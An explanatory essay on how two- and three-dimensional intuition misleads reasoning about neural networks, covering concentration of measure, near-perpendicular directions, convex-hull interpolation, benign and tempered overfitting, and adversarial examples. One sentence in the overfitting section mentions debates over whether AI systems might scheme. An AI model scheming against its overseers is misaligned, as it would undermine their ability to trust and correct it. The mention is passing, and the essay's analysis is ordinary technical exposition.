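# Where Low-Dimensional Geometric Intuition Has Misled Reasoning about Neural Networks

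## How high-dimensional space differs from the space we can draw

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. It might turn the pixel values of a photograph into scores for "cat" and "dog", or a stretch of encoded text into a probability for every possible next word. Its output also depends on a further list of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good enough. A one-megapixel colour photograph has three million values, and GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. A list of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, so people who work on neural networks describe these lists in geometric terms. They say that training runs downhill, that a new photograph falls inside or outside the training data, or that two trained networks sit in the same valley or in different ones.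 To make sense of such descriptions, people draw pictures in two or three dimensions.

Reasoning from two- or three-dimensional sketches often does no harm, but it has also led researchers to false conclusions, for instance about where training gets stuck or how easily a small change to an input can fool a network. In *Foundations of Data Science*, Blum, Hopcroft and Kannan warn that intuition from two or three dimensions "can be surprisingly off the mark" in high ones. It fails in only a few ways, and most of them follow from a short calculation.

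### One network, three spaces

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes networks as layered nonlinear maps. In the simplest kind, each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. Each layer's output is the next layer's input.

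Three spaces matter here, and much confusion starts with drawings that don't make clear which one they show. A point in input space is a possible input, such as a photograph. A point in activation space is an internal state of the network, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. A point in parameter space is a complete setting of the weights, so a whole trained network is a single point there. These spaces differ greatly in dimension even within one model. Luisto (2025), in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, lists the widths of several dozen language models, meaning how many numbers represent each token (a word or piece of a word). GPT-3's width is 12,288, while its parameter space has 175 billion dimensions.

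Training needs a measure of error. For each training example one compares the network's output with the desired output, scores the discrepancy, and averages the scores. The result, as a function L(w) of the weights w, is the loss, and its graph over parameter space is the loss landscape. The gradient ∇L is the list of slopes of this function, one for each weight. Read as a vector, it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length is the slope in that direction. Gradient descent, the basic method of training, takes a small step the opposite way, recomputes the gradient and repeats:

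new w = w − η ∇L(w)

where η sets the size of the step.

Slopes change from place to place, and the Hessian records how. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column per weight. It has a set of mutually perpendicular principal directions, and its eigenvalues κ₁, κ₂, … are the curvatures along them. Where the gradient is zero, as Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions*, set out, the curvatures fix the shape of the loss nearby:

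L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + ½ (κ₁Δ₁² + κ₂Δ₂² + … + κ_NΔ_N²)

Here N is the number of weights and Δ₁, Δ₂, … are the distances moved along the principal directions. If every curvature is positive, the point is a minimum. If some are positive and others negative, it is a saddle point, like the top of a mountain pass.

The blog post *The Loss Landscape* describes the image most people have of training, a walker in hilly country. Latitude and longitude stand for the weights, altitude for the loss, slope for the gradient, and the sharpness of the terrain for the Hessian. The post argues that this is hardly a metaphor, because the surface exists. But it extends in as many directions as there are weights, and no one has experience of moving through such a space.

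### Slices and projections

We can draw n-dimensional space on paper as a slice or as a projection. A CT image is a slice, showing one plane through the body and nothing in front of or behind it. An ordinary chest X-ray is a projection, which flattens the whole chest so that a rib and the lung behind it appear in the same spot.

A slice works like the CT image. To slice a loss landscape, one picks a point w and two directions, η and δ, and plots L(w + αη + βδ) for a range of values of α and β. Every value in the plot is exact, but the plot leaves out everything off the plane, which for GPT-3 means all but two of its 175 billion directions. A projection works like the X-ray. It keeps every point but discards the distances along the flattened directions, so two points that appear side by side may be far apart. Böttcher and Wheeler, like many others, call the loss plot described above a "projection",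 though by the distinction made here it is a slice.

The slices and shadows of a high-dimensional cube can differ greatly in volume. *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets* (Klartag, 2025), a series of lectures at ETH Zurich, gives a result for each. If a cube of side 1 in n dimensions is cut through its centre by a plane at any angle, the (n − 1)-dimensional slice has a volume between 1 and √2, however large n is. If the same cube is flattened onto that plane, its shadow has a volume of |θ₁| + … + |θ_n|, where θ is the unit vector perpendicular to the plane, and this sum can reach √n. For a cube in 10,000 dimensions and a plane perpendicular to its main diagonal, the slice has a volume of about 1.38 and the shadow a volume of 100. The opposite corners of this cube are 100 side-lengths apart, but someone who knew only the volumes of its slices would think it was compact.

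### The volume is on the outside

If a solid shape is shrunk by one per cent in every direction, the smaller copy has 0.99³ of the original volume in three dimensions, or about 97 per cent, so the outer skin holds about 3 per cent. In n dimensions the copy keeps 0.99ⁿ of the volume, because each dimension contributes a factor of 0.99. The lecture notes *Introduction to High Dimensional Data* give the general result that shrinking by a fraction ε leaves (1 − ε)ⁿ of the volume, which is at most e^(−εn). In 1,000 dimensions the one-per-cent skin holds nearly all the volume, since 0.99^1000 is about 0.00004. For a ball of radius 1, more than half the volume lies within 1/n of the surface. Almost no randomly chosen point in a high-dimensional ball is near the centre, even though the middle of a disc drawn on paper looks like a typical place to be.

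A high-dimensional Gaussian distribution also has most of its probability in a thin shell. Suppose each of n coordinates is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The resulting point is called a standard Gaussian vector. Each squared coordinate averages 1, so the squared length averages n and the length should be near √n. The squared length fluctuates by an amount of order √n, and since √(n ± √n) is about √n ± ½, the length fluctuates by an amount that does not grow with n. Vershynin, in *High-Dimensional Probability*, calls this the thin shell phenomenon. With n = 10,000, the length falls between 98 and 102 more than 99% of the time.

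In the usual two-dimensional scatter plot, samples from a Gaussian form a dense cloud that thins out from the centre. The density of a Gaussian is highest at the centre in every dimension, but in high dimensions the region near the centre has so little volume that almost no samples fall there.

### Nearly everything is perpendicular

We can compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose v is a fixed unit vector in n-dimensional space and u is a unit vector drawn at random, with every direction equally likely. If we choose coordinates so that v lies along the first axis, the cosine is u₁, the first coordinate of u. The squared coordinates of u add up to 1 because u has length 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so each averages 1/n. The cosine between two random directions therefore has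 a typical size of 1/√n, and is as often negative as positive.

In the plane, two random lines meet at 45 degrees on average. At GPT-3's width of 12,288 the typical cosine is 0.009, and the typical angle is within about half a degree of a right angle. Large cosines are rarer than this average alone would suggest. Vershynin proves that

probability that the cosine is at least t ≤ 2 exp(−nt²/2)

which for t = 0.1 at that width comes to less than one in 10²⁶.

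Very many directions can therefore fit into the space with hardly any overlap. If we draw M directions at random, they form about M²/2 pairs, and each pair has a cosine beyond ±t with probability at most 4 exp(−nt²/2). As long as M stays below about 0.7 × exp(nt²/4), the expected number of such pairs is less than one, so some set of M directions has none. With t = 0.1 and n = 12,288, that allows more than ten trillion directions, every pair within six degrees of perpendicular, although at most 12,288 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another. Researchers who study language models use this fact to explain how a model could give separate directions to more concepts than it has dimensions.

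"Exponentially many" can be fewer than it sounds, however. At a width of 768, that of the smaller version of Google's 2018 language model BERT, the same calculation with t = 0.1 guarantees only four directions, because the exponent, nt²/4, is small at this size. The coordinate axes alone supply 768. Luisto estimates that between a thousand and a hundred thousand directions can be reached in practice, which is more than 768 but far fewer than trillions.

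### Equators and Lévy's inequality

If v is the north pole of a sphere of radius 1, the height of any point on the sphere above the equatorial plane is its cosine with v. Typical heights are therefore about 1/√n, so nearly the whole surface lies in a thin band around the equator. The same is true of any other equator, because the choice of pole was arbitrary.

Once an equator of a high-dimensional sphere is fixed, few points lie far from it. But no point lies near all equators at once, because every point is the pole of some equator and is as far from that one as possible. The order of choice matters for neural networks because an attacker may see the point first and then choose the direction that sets the equator.

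Behind the equatorial band stands a more general result, the isoperimetric inequality of the French mathematician Paul Lévy. In words: among all regions of a sphere with a given area, round caps have the smallest boundary, and they also gain the least when one adds to the region every point within a given distance. A cap that covers half the sphere is a hemisphere, and widening a hemisphere a little takes in one side of the equatorial band, which is nearly all of the remaining half. Since no region of that size gains less, any region that covers half the sphere, however ragged or scattered, grows to nearly everything as well. Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek (2024), in *Optimal Constants in Concentration Inequalities on the Sphere*, give a neat version with explicit constants. Let A be a region that covers at least half of the unit sphere in n dimensions, with n at least 3, and let A_t contain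 every point within distance t of A, measured along the surface. Then

share of the sphere in A_t ≥ 1 − ½ exp(−nt²/2)

On an ordinary globe, extending the southern hemisphere about six degrees north of the equator raises its share of the surface from 50 to 55 per cent. On a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, the same extension raises its share from 50 to more than 99.6 per cent.

Aubrun and colleagues also state the result for functions. If f changes by at most K per unit of distance, the share of the sphere on which f differs from its median by more than t is at most exp(−nt²/2K²). Such a function will look almost constant when sampled at random points, even if it has peaks.

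Mathematicians call these results concentration of measure. For many high-dimensional distributions, nearly all the mass lies close to any set that holds half of it. Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart (2012) say the subject really began in the early 1970s, when Vitali Milman used Lévy's inequality to reprove a theorem about the cross-sections of convex bodies. They also mention an earlier source, Émile Borel's geometric reading of the law of large numbers, which makes the results easier to understand. Bar and Pozdnyakov (2024), in *High Dimensional Space Oddity*, consider the 2ⁿ corners of a cube whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. If one corner is fixed and another is picked at random, whether they agree in a given coordinate is a coin toss, so with 10,000 coordinates they disagree in about 5,000, give or take 50. Two corners that disagree in exactly half their coordinates are perpendicular as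 seen from the centre, so two random corners are usually nearly perpendicular for the same reason that 10,000 coin tosses usually give about half heads.

### Hamming's cube

The mathematician Richard Hamming, known for error-correcting codes, thought engineers should learn about high-dimensional space. In the lecture *n-Dimensional Space*, Hamming (1995) observed that engineers' products have three dimensions, but they design them in a space with one dimension for every adjustable parameter. The lecture's best-known example requires only the Pythagorean theorem.

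A square of side 4 can be divided into quarters, each containing a circle of radius 1. A smaller circle fits in the middle, touching all four. The centres of the large circles are √2 from the middle, so the small one has radius √2 − 1, about 0.41. In three dimensions, a cube of side 4 holds eight unit spheres, and the central sphere has radius √3 − 1, about 0.73. In n dimensions, there are 2ⁿ unit spheres, each centred √n from the middle, so the central sphere has radius √n − 1. The faces of the cube stay at distance 2 from the middle. In four dimensions, the central sphere is as big as its neighbours, and in nine it touches the faces. In ten, its radius is 2.16, so it extends outside the cube, although it still touches all 1,024 spheres around it. As n grows further, most of its volume ends up outside the cube, according to Bar and Pozdnyakov.

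One popular video on the puzzle ended with the joke that high-dimensional spheres must be spiky. The LessWrong post *higher dimensional spheres are not spiky* responds with a better-chosen drawing, a slice of the cube along the diagonal of a face. The slice is a rectangle 4 wide and 4√(n − 1) long, and the central sphere appears in it as an ordinary circle in every dimension. For n = 10 the rectangle measures 4 by 12. The corner spheres sit towards its ends, with a gap of 4 between them along each long side, and the circle extends beyond the rectangle through these gaps. The drawing still leaves out a lot, since most of the points where the corner spheres touch the cube's faces lie outside the slice.

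Bar and Pozdnyakov give another way to show that the corner spheres do not really enclose the centre in high dimensions. They imagine a lamp at the centre and consider how much of its light the spheres block. The spheres block all of it in the plane and 73 per cent in three dimensions. As n increases, the share falls towards zero, even though the number of spheres doubles with each added dimension.

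People drew a square with five circles in it and inferred that the outer spheres would also enclose the central one in higher dimensions. The drawing left out the effect of dimension on the distance from the centre to the corners, which grows like √n while the distance to the faces stays the same. In three dimensions the outer spheres already no longer enclose the central one, and from ten dimensions on it extends beyond the cube. Any argument that relies on a sketch can be examined the same way, by asking what was drawn, what was inferred, what the drawing left out and what is true.

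The answer also depends on the definition of distance. Hamming repeated the exercise with distance defined as the largest difference in any single coordinate. Under that definition the spheres are cubes, the corner cubes fill the big cube, and the central one has radius 0 in every dimension.

### A random step and the steepest step

The fact about random directions has a consequence for anyone who tests a network by disturbing it at random. Let f be a smooth function of n variables. It could be the loss as a function of the weights, or the score for "cat" as a function of the pixels. Move a small distance ε from the point x in the direction of a unit vector u. To first order,

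f(x + εu) ≈ f(x) + ε |∇f(x)| cos φ

where |∇f(x)| is the length of the gradient and φ is the angle between u and the gradient. A step straight along the gradient has cos φ = 1 and changes f by ε |∇f(x)|, the most that any step of that length can achieve. For a random step, cos φ is the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one, so its typical size is 1/√n. A random step therefore changes f about √n times less than an equally long step along the gradient.

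| Space | Dimensions n | Steepest step compared with a typical random one (√n) | Chance that a random step raises f at least a tenth as much as the steepest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary space | 3 | 1.7 times | 45% |
| Activations, smaller BERT | 768 | 28 times | under 5% |
| Activations, GPT-3 | 12,288 | 111 times | under 10^−26 |
| Pixels, one-megapixel colour photograph | 3 million | 1,700 times | under 10^−6,500 |
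| Weights, GPT-3 | 175 billion | 418,000 times | under 10^−380,000,000 |

The last column, apart from its first entry, comes from Vershynin's bound on large cosines. Repeating the random test does not help, because in the bottom rows no feasible number of random steps would include one that comes within a factor of ten of the steepest step. People bring to the subject their experience of three dimensions, where a handful of random steps gives a fair idea of the worst that can happen.

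The comparison holds for steps of equal total length. Random noise of size σ on every pixel is a step of length about σ√n, and it changes f by roughly σ |∇f(x)|. A step of length σ along the gradient changes f by about the same amount, although for the photograph it is 1,700 times shorter. So a network can classify a visibly noisy picture correctly and still fail on an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly to make the network misclassify it.

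The formula is also first-order, so it holds only for steps short enough that the slope stays roughly constant. At a minimum the gradient is zero, and the change over a short step depends on the curvatures instead. The curvature along a random direction is, on average, the mean of all the principal curvatures, which may be much smaller than the largest. The gap between a random direction and the worst one can then be wider or narrower than √n, depending on how the curvatures are distributed.

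### Where these facts stop holding

Picturing high-dimensional space as a place where everything is on the surface and everything is perpendicular to everything else also misleads. In his lecture, Hamming reasoned that because nearly all the volume of a ball lies near its surface, the best design will almost always lie on the surface of the space of possible designs, with some parameter at its extreme. This would follow if the best design were equally likely to be anywhere in that space, but where the volume lies does not determine where the optimum is. A quality measure that peaks at moderate values of every parameter has its optimum in the interior, regardless of the number of dimensions.

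The derivations above assumed an even spread. Vershynin calls a random vector isotropic if its average squared component is the same (equal to 1, in the standard scaling) in every direction. A standard Gaussian is isotropic. Real data generally are not, and Vershynin's formulas show what changes. Let λ₁, …, λ_n be the average squared components of the data along its principal directions. The typical cosine between two independent draws is then roughly

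√(λ₁² + … + λ_n²) / (λ₁ + … + λ_n)

When all the λ's are equal, this reduces to 1/√n. When k of them are equal and the rest are negligible, it gives 1/√k, however large n is. For example, data with 10,000 coordinates that vary in only 25 directions have typical cosines of 0.2 instead of 0.01. Vershynin remarks that real data often have a few large λ's and a long tail of small ones.

Luisto computed the cosine between every pair of token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the network processes them, in 13 older and fairly small language models. Isotropic vectors in 768 dimensions would have cosines with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.036. The measured averages ranged from 0.02 in one version of RoBERTa to 0.53 in DistilBERT, with GPT-2 at 0.27. Cosines near −1 were rare. Someone who assumed that two arbitrary token embeddings must be almost perpendicular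 because the space has 768 dimensions would therefore have been wrong about most of these models.

Isotropy alone is not quite enough either. Vershynin's "worst" example is a vector that picks one of the n coordinate axes at random and goes a distance √n along it. This vector is exactly isotropic, but two independent draws are either identical or perpendicular, and the component along a given axis is zero except once in n draws on average, when it is √n. The bounds on rare large values, which the table above mostly relies on, fail completely for this vector.

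Drawing a direction from a standard Gaussian gives an even spread by construction, so the √n gap holds in that experiment regardless of the network or its data. The gap isn't guaranteed for directions chosen in other ways, such as the gradient a training step follows or the worst-case direction an attacker searches for.

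## Interpolation: inside the training data, and through every training point

A common explanation of why neural networks work is that they interpolate. This can mean that a new input lies among the training inputs, like a village surrounded by others on a map, or that the network fits its training data exactly, like a curve that passes through every dot on a graph. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, warn readers not to confuse the two, since neither implies the other. People misled by the map thought that networks face an easy task, while those misled by the curve thought that networks were bound to fail at it.

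### The convex hull

If we stretch a rubber band around some dots on paper, the region inside it is their convex hull. In any number of dimensions, the hull of the training points x₁, …, x_n is the set of all their weighted averages

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_n x_n

where no weight aᵢ is negative and the weights add up to 1. To find out whether a new point lies in the hull, one looks for weights that produce it, which Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, set out as a routine problem in linear programming. If no such weights exist, some flat plane separates the new point from all the training points.

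Balestriero and colleagues call it a misconception that networks do well on new inputs because those inputs fall within the convex hull of the training data. Many researchers had assumed that new inputs usually land inside this hull, as new points do in two dimensions, where the hull of a hundred points scattered evenly over a disc covers more than four-fifths of it.

A Gaussian example shows why. If the training points and the new point are all drawn independently from a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, the new point is about √100 = 10 units from the origin. The direction from the origin to the new point doesn't depend on the training points, so their components along it are ordinary draws from a standard normal distribution, and the largest of a million such draws is about 5. A plane perpendicular to this direction and 7 units from the origin therefore separates the new point from all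 the training points. It would take about 10²³ training points to give an even chance that one of them reaches as far in this direction as the new point.

### How many points it takes

Balestriero and colleagues begin with a theorem about n training points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. They state that, for large d, a new point almost certainly falls inside the convex hull of the training points if n is above 2^(d/2)/d and outside it if n is below. At d = 100, this threshold is about 10¹³ points. That is far too few to enclose a new point, because a threshold near 2^(d/2) instead gives the number of points one can draw before any of them lands inside the hull of the others.

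A new point drawn uniformly from a high-dimensional ball is unlikely to lie in the convex hull of n other points from the ball unless n is very large. Let y be any point in the hull of points x₁, …, x_n from a d-dimensional ball of radius 1 centred at the origin. Since y is a weighted average of the xᵢ, |y|² is the same weighted average of the products xᵢ·y, so at least one of these products is at least |y|². For that xᵢ, y lies in the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the origin to xᵢ. This ball has radius at most ½, so it has at most 1/2^d of the original ball's volume. The n smaller balls together cover the hull, so the hull fills at most n/2^d of the original ball. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions II* (2013) credits this covering to Elekes. For d = 100 and n = 10¹³, the hull fills less than one part in 10¹⁷ of the ball.

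In *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes*, Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018) prove the correct thresholds for a new point. For a ball, n must grow roughly like d^((d+1)/2), which is about 10¹⁰¹ at d = 100. For Gaussian points, the threshold is near e^(d/2), or about 5 × 10²¹ at d = 100. These results are limits for large d, so the figures for d = 100 are rough, but the correction strengthens the original paper's conclusion.

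Photographs are not Gaussian, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They used only a central patch of each image and expanded it step by step to include more pixels. The share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell roughly exponentially with the number of pixel values and was negligible long before the patch covered the whole image.

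They then tested activation space, where a network might arrange images in a way that makes interpolation more likely. ResNet18, a trained image network, represents each image with 512 numbers, and they picked some of these at random. With 10 of the numbers, at least 90 per cent of test images lay inside the hull in all three collections. With 30, the share was 14 per cent for MNIST, 1 per cent for ImageNet and zero for CIFAR. The paper concludes that above about 100 dimensions interpolation in this sense "almost surely never happens". The networks classify the images well anyway, so their success can't be due to the images lying inside the hull.

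### Curved data and distance

Balestriero and colleagues argue that the chance that a new image falls inside the hull of the training images depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data. It doesn't depend on the ambient dimension, which is the number of coordinates, or the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of variables needed to describe the data. Images have far fewer degrees of freedom than pixels, but this doesn't guarantee that the subspace is low-dimensional, because a curved sheet with few intrinsic dimensions may need a flat subspace with many.

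A circle in the plane has one intrinsic dimension, yet a new point on it always lies outside the convex hull of the existing points, however many there are, because the straight line between two neighbours passes inside the arc. But if we describe each point by its angle, the new point falls between its neighbours. Hull membership therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, and a network can change coordinates nonlinearly.

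Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, looked for such bent coordinates in small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers whose last hidden layer had 128 units. An autoencoder, a network that passes its input through a narrow layer and reconstructs it, compressed the 128 activations to between 2 and 16 numbers. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in those coordinates the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull.

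Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found no sign of such a low-dimensional space, since all CIFAR-10 test images were outside the hull even in a 64-dimensional layer of a trained network. The two results are compatible because Yousefzadeh used the layer's own coordinates, while the autoencoder transforms them nonlinearly. Tens of thousands of points can be expected to enclose most new ones in four dimensions, so Bonnasse-Gahot's result is informative because it shows that so few numbers preserve the accuracy.

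Yousefzadeh measured how far test images lie from the hull, which addresses another objection, that they may be only slightly outside it. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, on a scale where two training images are on average 4,838 apart and the most distant pair 13,621. Moving a test image to the nearest point of the hull visibly altered the object in it. When Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixel values at random, the test points lay much farther from the hull. Real test images are therefore a moderate distance outside the hull, too far to dismiss as noise but much closer than unrelated points would be.

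Distance also predicts errors better than hull membership does. When each image was represented by 16 numbers from the autoencoder, about half the test images fell inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare the two predictors. Images close to a training example were more likely to get the right label, whether they were inside or outside the hull, and hull membership added little reliable information. Barbiero and colleagues had already suggested that a model may do better just outside the hull, near training points, than inside it where training points are sparse.

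The claim that networks only interpolate is therefore false if interpolating means staying inside the convex hull of the training inputs. The weaker claim that accuracy tends to fall with distance from the training examples still holds. Bonnasse-Gahot takes this as evidence that such networks cannot go far beyond their data, but the experiments covered only small image classifiers and don't show how far a large language model can go.

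The weaker claim is already useful in practice. Engineers sometimes build a learned model into an optimisation problem, for example to find the strongest concrete mixture, and the optimiser may pick an input far from the data, where the model is wrong. Zhu and Burer (2025), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, describe several ways to confine the search. One restricts it to the convex hull of the data. Another, which they motivate with the result of Balestriero and colleagues, enlarges the hull by a fixed distance on every side.

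### What "in distribution" cannot mean

In the hull experiments, nearly all the test images lay outside the hull, although they came from the same collections as the training images, which is what researchers ordinarily mean by "in distribution". This rules out the picture of an in-distribution point as one that lies inside a cloud of training points. People often have that picture in mind when they say that a network is reliable in distribution and unreliable outside it.

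The hull also contains many points that are out of distribution. Averaging two photographs gives a double exposure, and averaging a whole training set gives a blur, but both lie in the hull because it contains every weighted average of the training points. For high-dimensional Gaussian data, the hull of a large enough sample contains the origin, though almost no samples fall near it.

A distribution assigns probabilities to inputs, so whether a set of inputs is in distribution depends on the process that produced it. A convex hull can represent this idea if its corners are distributions instead of individual inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) describes such a hull for training data from several sources, each with its own distribution. Every mixture of these distributions is a point in the hull. With three sources the hull is a triangle, and a flat drawing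 of it is accurate however many pixels the images have. Changing the proportions of the sources keeps the data inside the triangle. If all the sources showed cows on grass, photographs of cows on beaches fall outside it.

### A curve through every dot

If test images lie outside the hull, the training examples alone don't determine what a network does with them, because many functions fit the same data and training selects one. Yousefzadeh trained small networks on a two-dimensional problem and found that networks that fit the training points perfectly could still differ outside the hull, depending on how the training had gone.

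The best-known drawing of a perfect fit shows perhaps ten noisy measurements and a polynomial of degree nine that passes through all of them and swings wildly in between. It suggests that a function chosen to fit the data perfectly will be a bad one. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) quotes a textbook as saying that such fits are "unlikely to predict future data well at all". People concluded that a network with zero training error must have memorised the noise and would predict badly. People debating whether AI systems might scheme use this expectation as an analogy. The review *Deep learning* (2021) notes that "overfitting" had come to mean both an unusually close fit and the poor predictions that were supposed to follow.

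Bartlett and colleagues cite an experiment in which standard neural network image classifiers fitted every training example, including many with wrong labels, and still made reasonably accurate predictions on new images. To understand how this can happen, they studied linear regression, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. When there are more coordinates than training examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. They analysed the one with the smallest length, which is also the one gradient descent finds if it starts from zero.

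### Where the noise goes

Suppose each input has one strong coordinate with variance 1, which determines the true answer, and a tail of p faint coordinates, each with a small variance ε, which are unrelated to the true answer. There are n training examples, with p much larger than n, and each observed answer contains a random error eᵢ with variance σ².

Every tail has a squared length of about pε, and because there are so many faint coordinates, the tails of different examples are nearly perpendicular. The fit can therefore absorb the error in example i by adding a multiple of that example's own tail tᵢ to the weights:

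change in weights = eᵢ tᵢ / (pε)

This shifts the prediction for example i by eᵢ and hardly affects the other training examples. A new input has a tail of its own, nearly perpendicular to all the others. Its product with tᵢ is typically about ε√p, so the absorbed error shifts the new prediction by only about eᵢ/√p. The n shifts have random signs and partly cancel, which leaves a total of about σ√(n/p), or in squared terms

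extra squared error from noise ≈ σ² × n/p

With 1,000 examples and 100,000 faint coordinates, the model reproduces every error in its training data, and those errors add 1 per cent of σ² to its squared error on new inputs. If the faint coordinates are too strong, however, they also fit part of the true signal. If ε is 0.0001, then pε is 10, and the weight on the strong coordinate is about 1 per cent too small, since 1,000/(1,000 + 10) is about 0.99.

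Bartlett and colleagues prove the general version. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the data along their principal directions. Two "effective ranks" measure how many weak directions remain after the k strongest:

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …)

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. If k* is small compared with n, the noise costs, up to constant factors,

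σ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*})

The first term is the usual error from estimating k* strong directions from n examples. The second is small when there are many more weak directions than examples. In the example above, k* is 1 and R_{k*} is p. R also determines the typical cosine between uneven data points, which is 1/√R₀. Overfitting is benign, meaning the predictions approach the best possible, when both terms go to zero and the total variance, measured by r₀, is small compared with n.

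### Why the drawing fails, and when it is right

In the graph of the wiggly polynomial, each input has only one coordinate. A new input between two training inputs is close to both, with no other coordinates to set it apart. When the curve bends to reach a noisy training point, it therefore also changes the predictions for nearby inputs.

A polynomial of degree nine has ten coefficients, one for each dot in the drawing, so only one such polynomial fits and there is no smaller one to choose. Bartlett and colleagues consider linear regression with evenly spread data and as many parameters as examples. Noise then adds at least a fixed fraction of σ² to the test error, no matter how much data there is. As the number of parameters grows, the test error often falls, rises to a peak where the model can only just fit every example, as in the drawing, and then falls again. This pattern is known as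 double descent.

A curve can pass through noisy data points harmlessly if it follows the true function nearly everywhere and leaves it only in a narrow spike at each point. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) show such a curve in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*. But ordinary methods in one dimension don't produce spikes. If we join the points with straight lines, noise of variance σ² at each point gives a prediction a fraction t of the way between two neighboring points a noise variance of σ²((1 − t)² + t²), which averages two-thirds of σ². More data brings the points closer together but does not reduce this average.

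Mallinar and colleagues call such behaviour tempered overfitting. As the training set grows, the error settles at a constant above the best possible. In benign overfitting it falls to the best possible, and in catastrophic overfitting it grows without limit or, for classification, ends up no better than guessing. They worked out when each occurs for kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity of a new input to the training inputs and is equivalent to linear regression with a very large number of features. If the variances of these features fall off as a power law, λᵢ = i^(−α) with α above 1, the test error approaches ασ², of which σ² is unavoidable. For the Laplace kernel, a common similarity measure, and for a standard model of very wide networks, the excess is about σ²/d, where d is the dimension of the data. That is 10 per cent of σ² at d = 10 and 1 per cent at d = 100. The formula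 is approximate, and at d = 1 it gives σ², whereas the true excess from joining the dots is two-thirds of that.

Real networks also turned out to be tempered. Mallinar and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and vehicles, flipped some of the labels, and trained image classifiers to zero error on them. Flipping more labels raised the test error, which levelled off above zero as the training set grew. With similar networks on another image collection, stopping training before the network had fitted the wrong labels gave nearly benign results. The old warning about fitting noise was therefore partly right, since doing so does harm these networks, though much less than the polynomial suggests. The experiments used datasets of moderate size at most.

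Bartlett and colleagues reached a more favourable result because they let the dimension grow faster than the number of examples. Mallinar and colleagues held the dimension fixed while the data grew, which they consider more realistic. Bartlett and colleagues also found that, for fixed data in infinitely many dimensions, overfitting is benign only if the variances shrink at almost exactly the rate 1/k. The shape of the distribution can matter as well as its variances. According to *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026), when the size of the weights is measured by the sum of their absolute values, overfitting can be benign for Gaussian data but not for other data, or the reverse.

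Much of this theory concerns linear models, so benign overfitting may not be peculiar to deep learning. Wilson (2025) argues that it isn't in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, and reproduces both benign overfitting and double descent with simple linear models. Wilson attributes these effects to a soft inductive bias, meaning that the model can represent a huge range of functions, including ones that fit pure noise, but favors some over others. The minimum-length rule in linear regression is one such bias. On this view, the mistake was to judge a model by the most erratic function it could represent. Wilson grants that deep learning is different and mysterious in other ways, and a linear model cannot show which functions deep network training favors.

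## Adversarial examples and the drawing of a decision boundary

The usual drawing of a classifier shows a cloud of red dots, a cloud of blue dots and a curve between them. The curve is the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes from one class to the other. Most dots lie well away from it, and the few errors are dots on the wrong side. The drawing suggests that a correctly classified photograph is usually far from any misclassified one, and that if a network makes few errors, small changes to its input will rarely cause one.

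Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) call this image "highly misleading" in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. If it were accurate, making a network mistake a cat for guacamole would require moving the cat photograph towards the guacamole photographs, and the result would start to look green and mushy. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently found that far smaller changes are enough. The resulting adversarial examples look just like the originals to a person, and the changes mostly look like faint random noise.

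### Pockets, and small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the errors sit in tiny "pockets" of input space. These pockets would have to be so rare that random testing almost never hits one, even though almost every input has one nearby. In a two-dimensional drawing, this would put a speck of the wrong colour beside almost every dot, which made networks look highly nonlinear.

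In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear. Suppose the score for "cat" is a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour photograph, each between 0 and 1, and every weight is +1 or −1. If we change every value by 0.01 with random signs, the changes mostly cancel, and the score moves by about 0.01 × √150,528, or 4. If we give each change the same sign as its weight, nothing cancels, and the score moves by 0.01 × 150,528, or about 1,500. With n values, the steepest step moves the score about √n times as far as a random one. The misclassified inputs in this example fill one whole side of a flat boundary rather than forming pockets.

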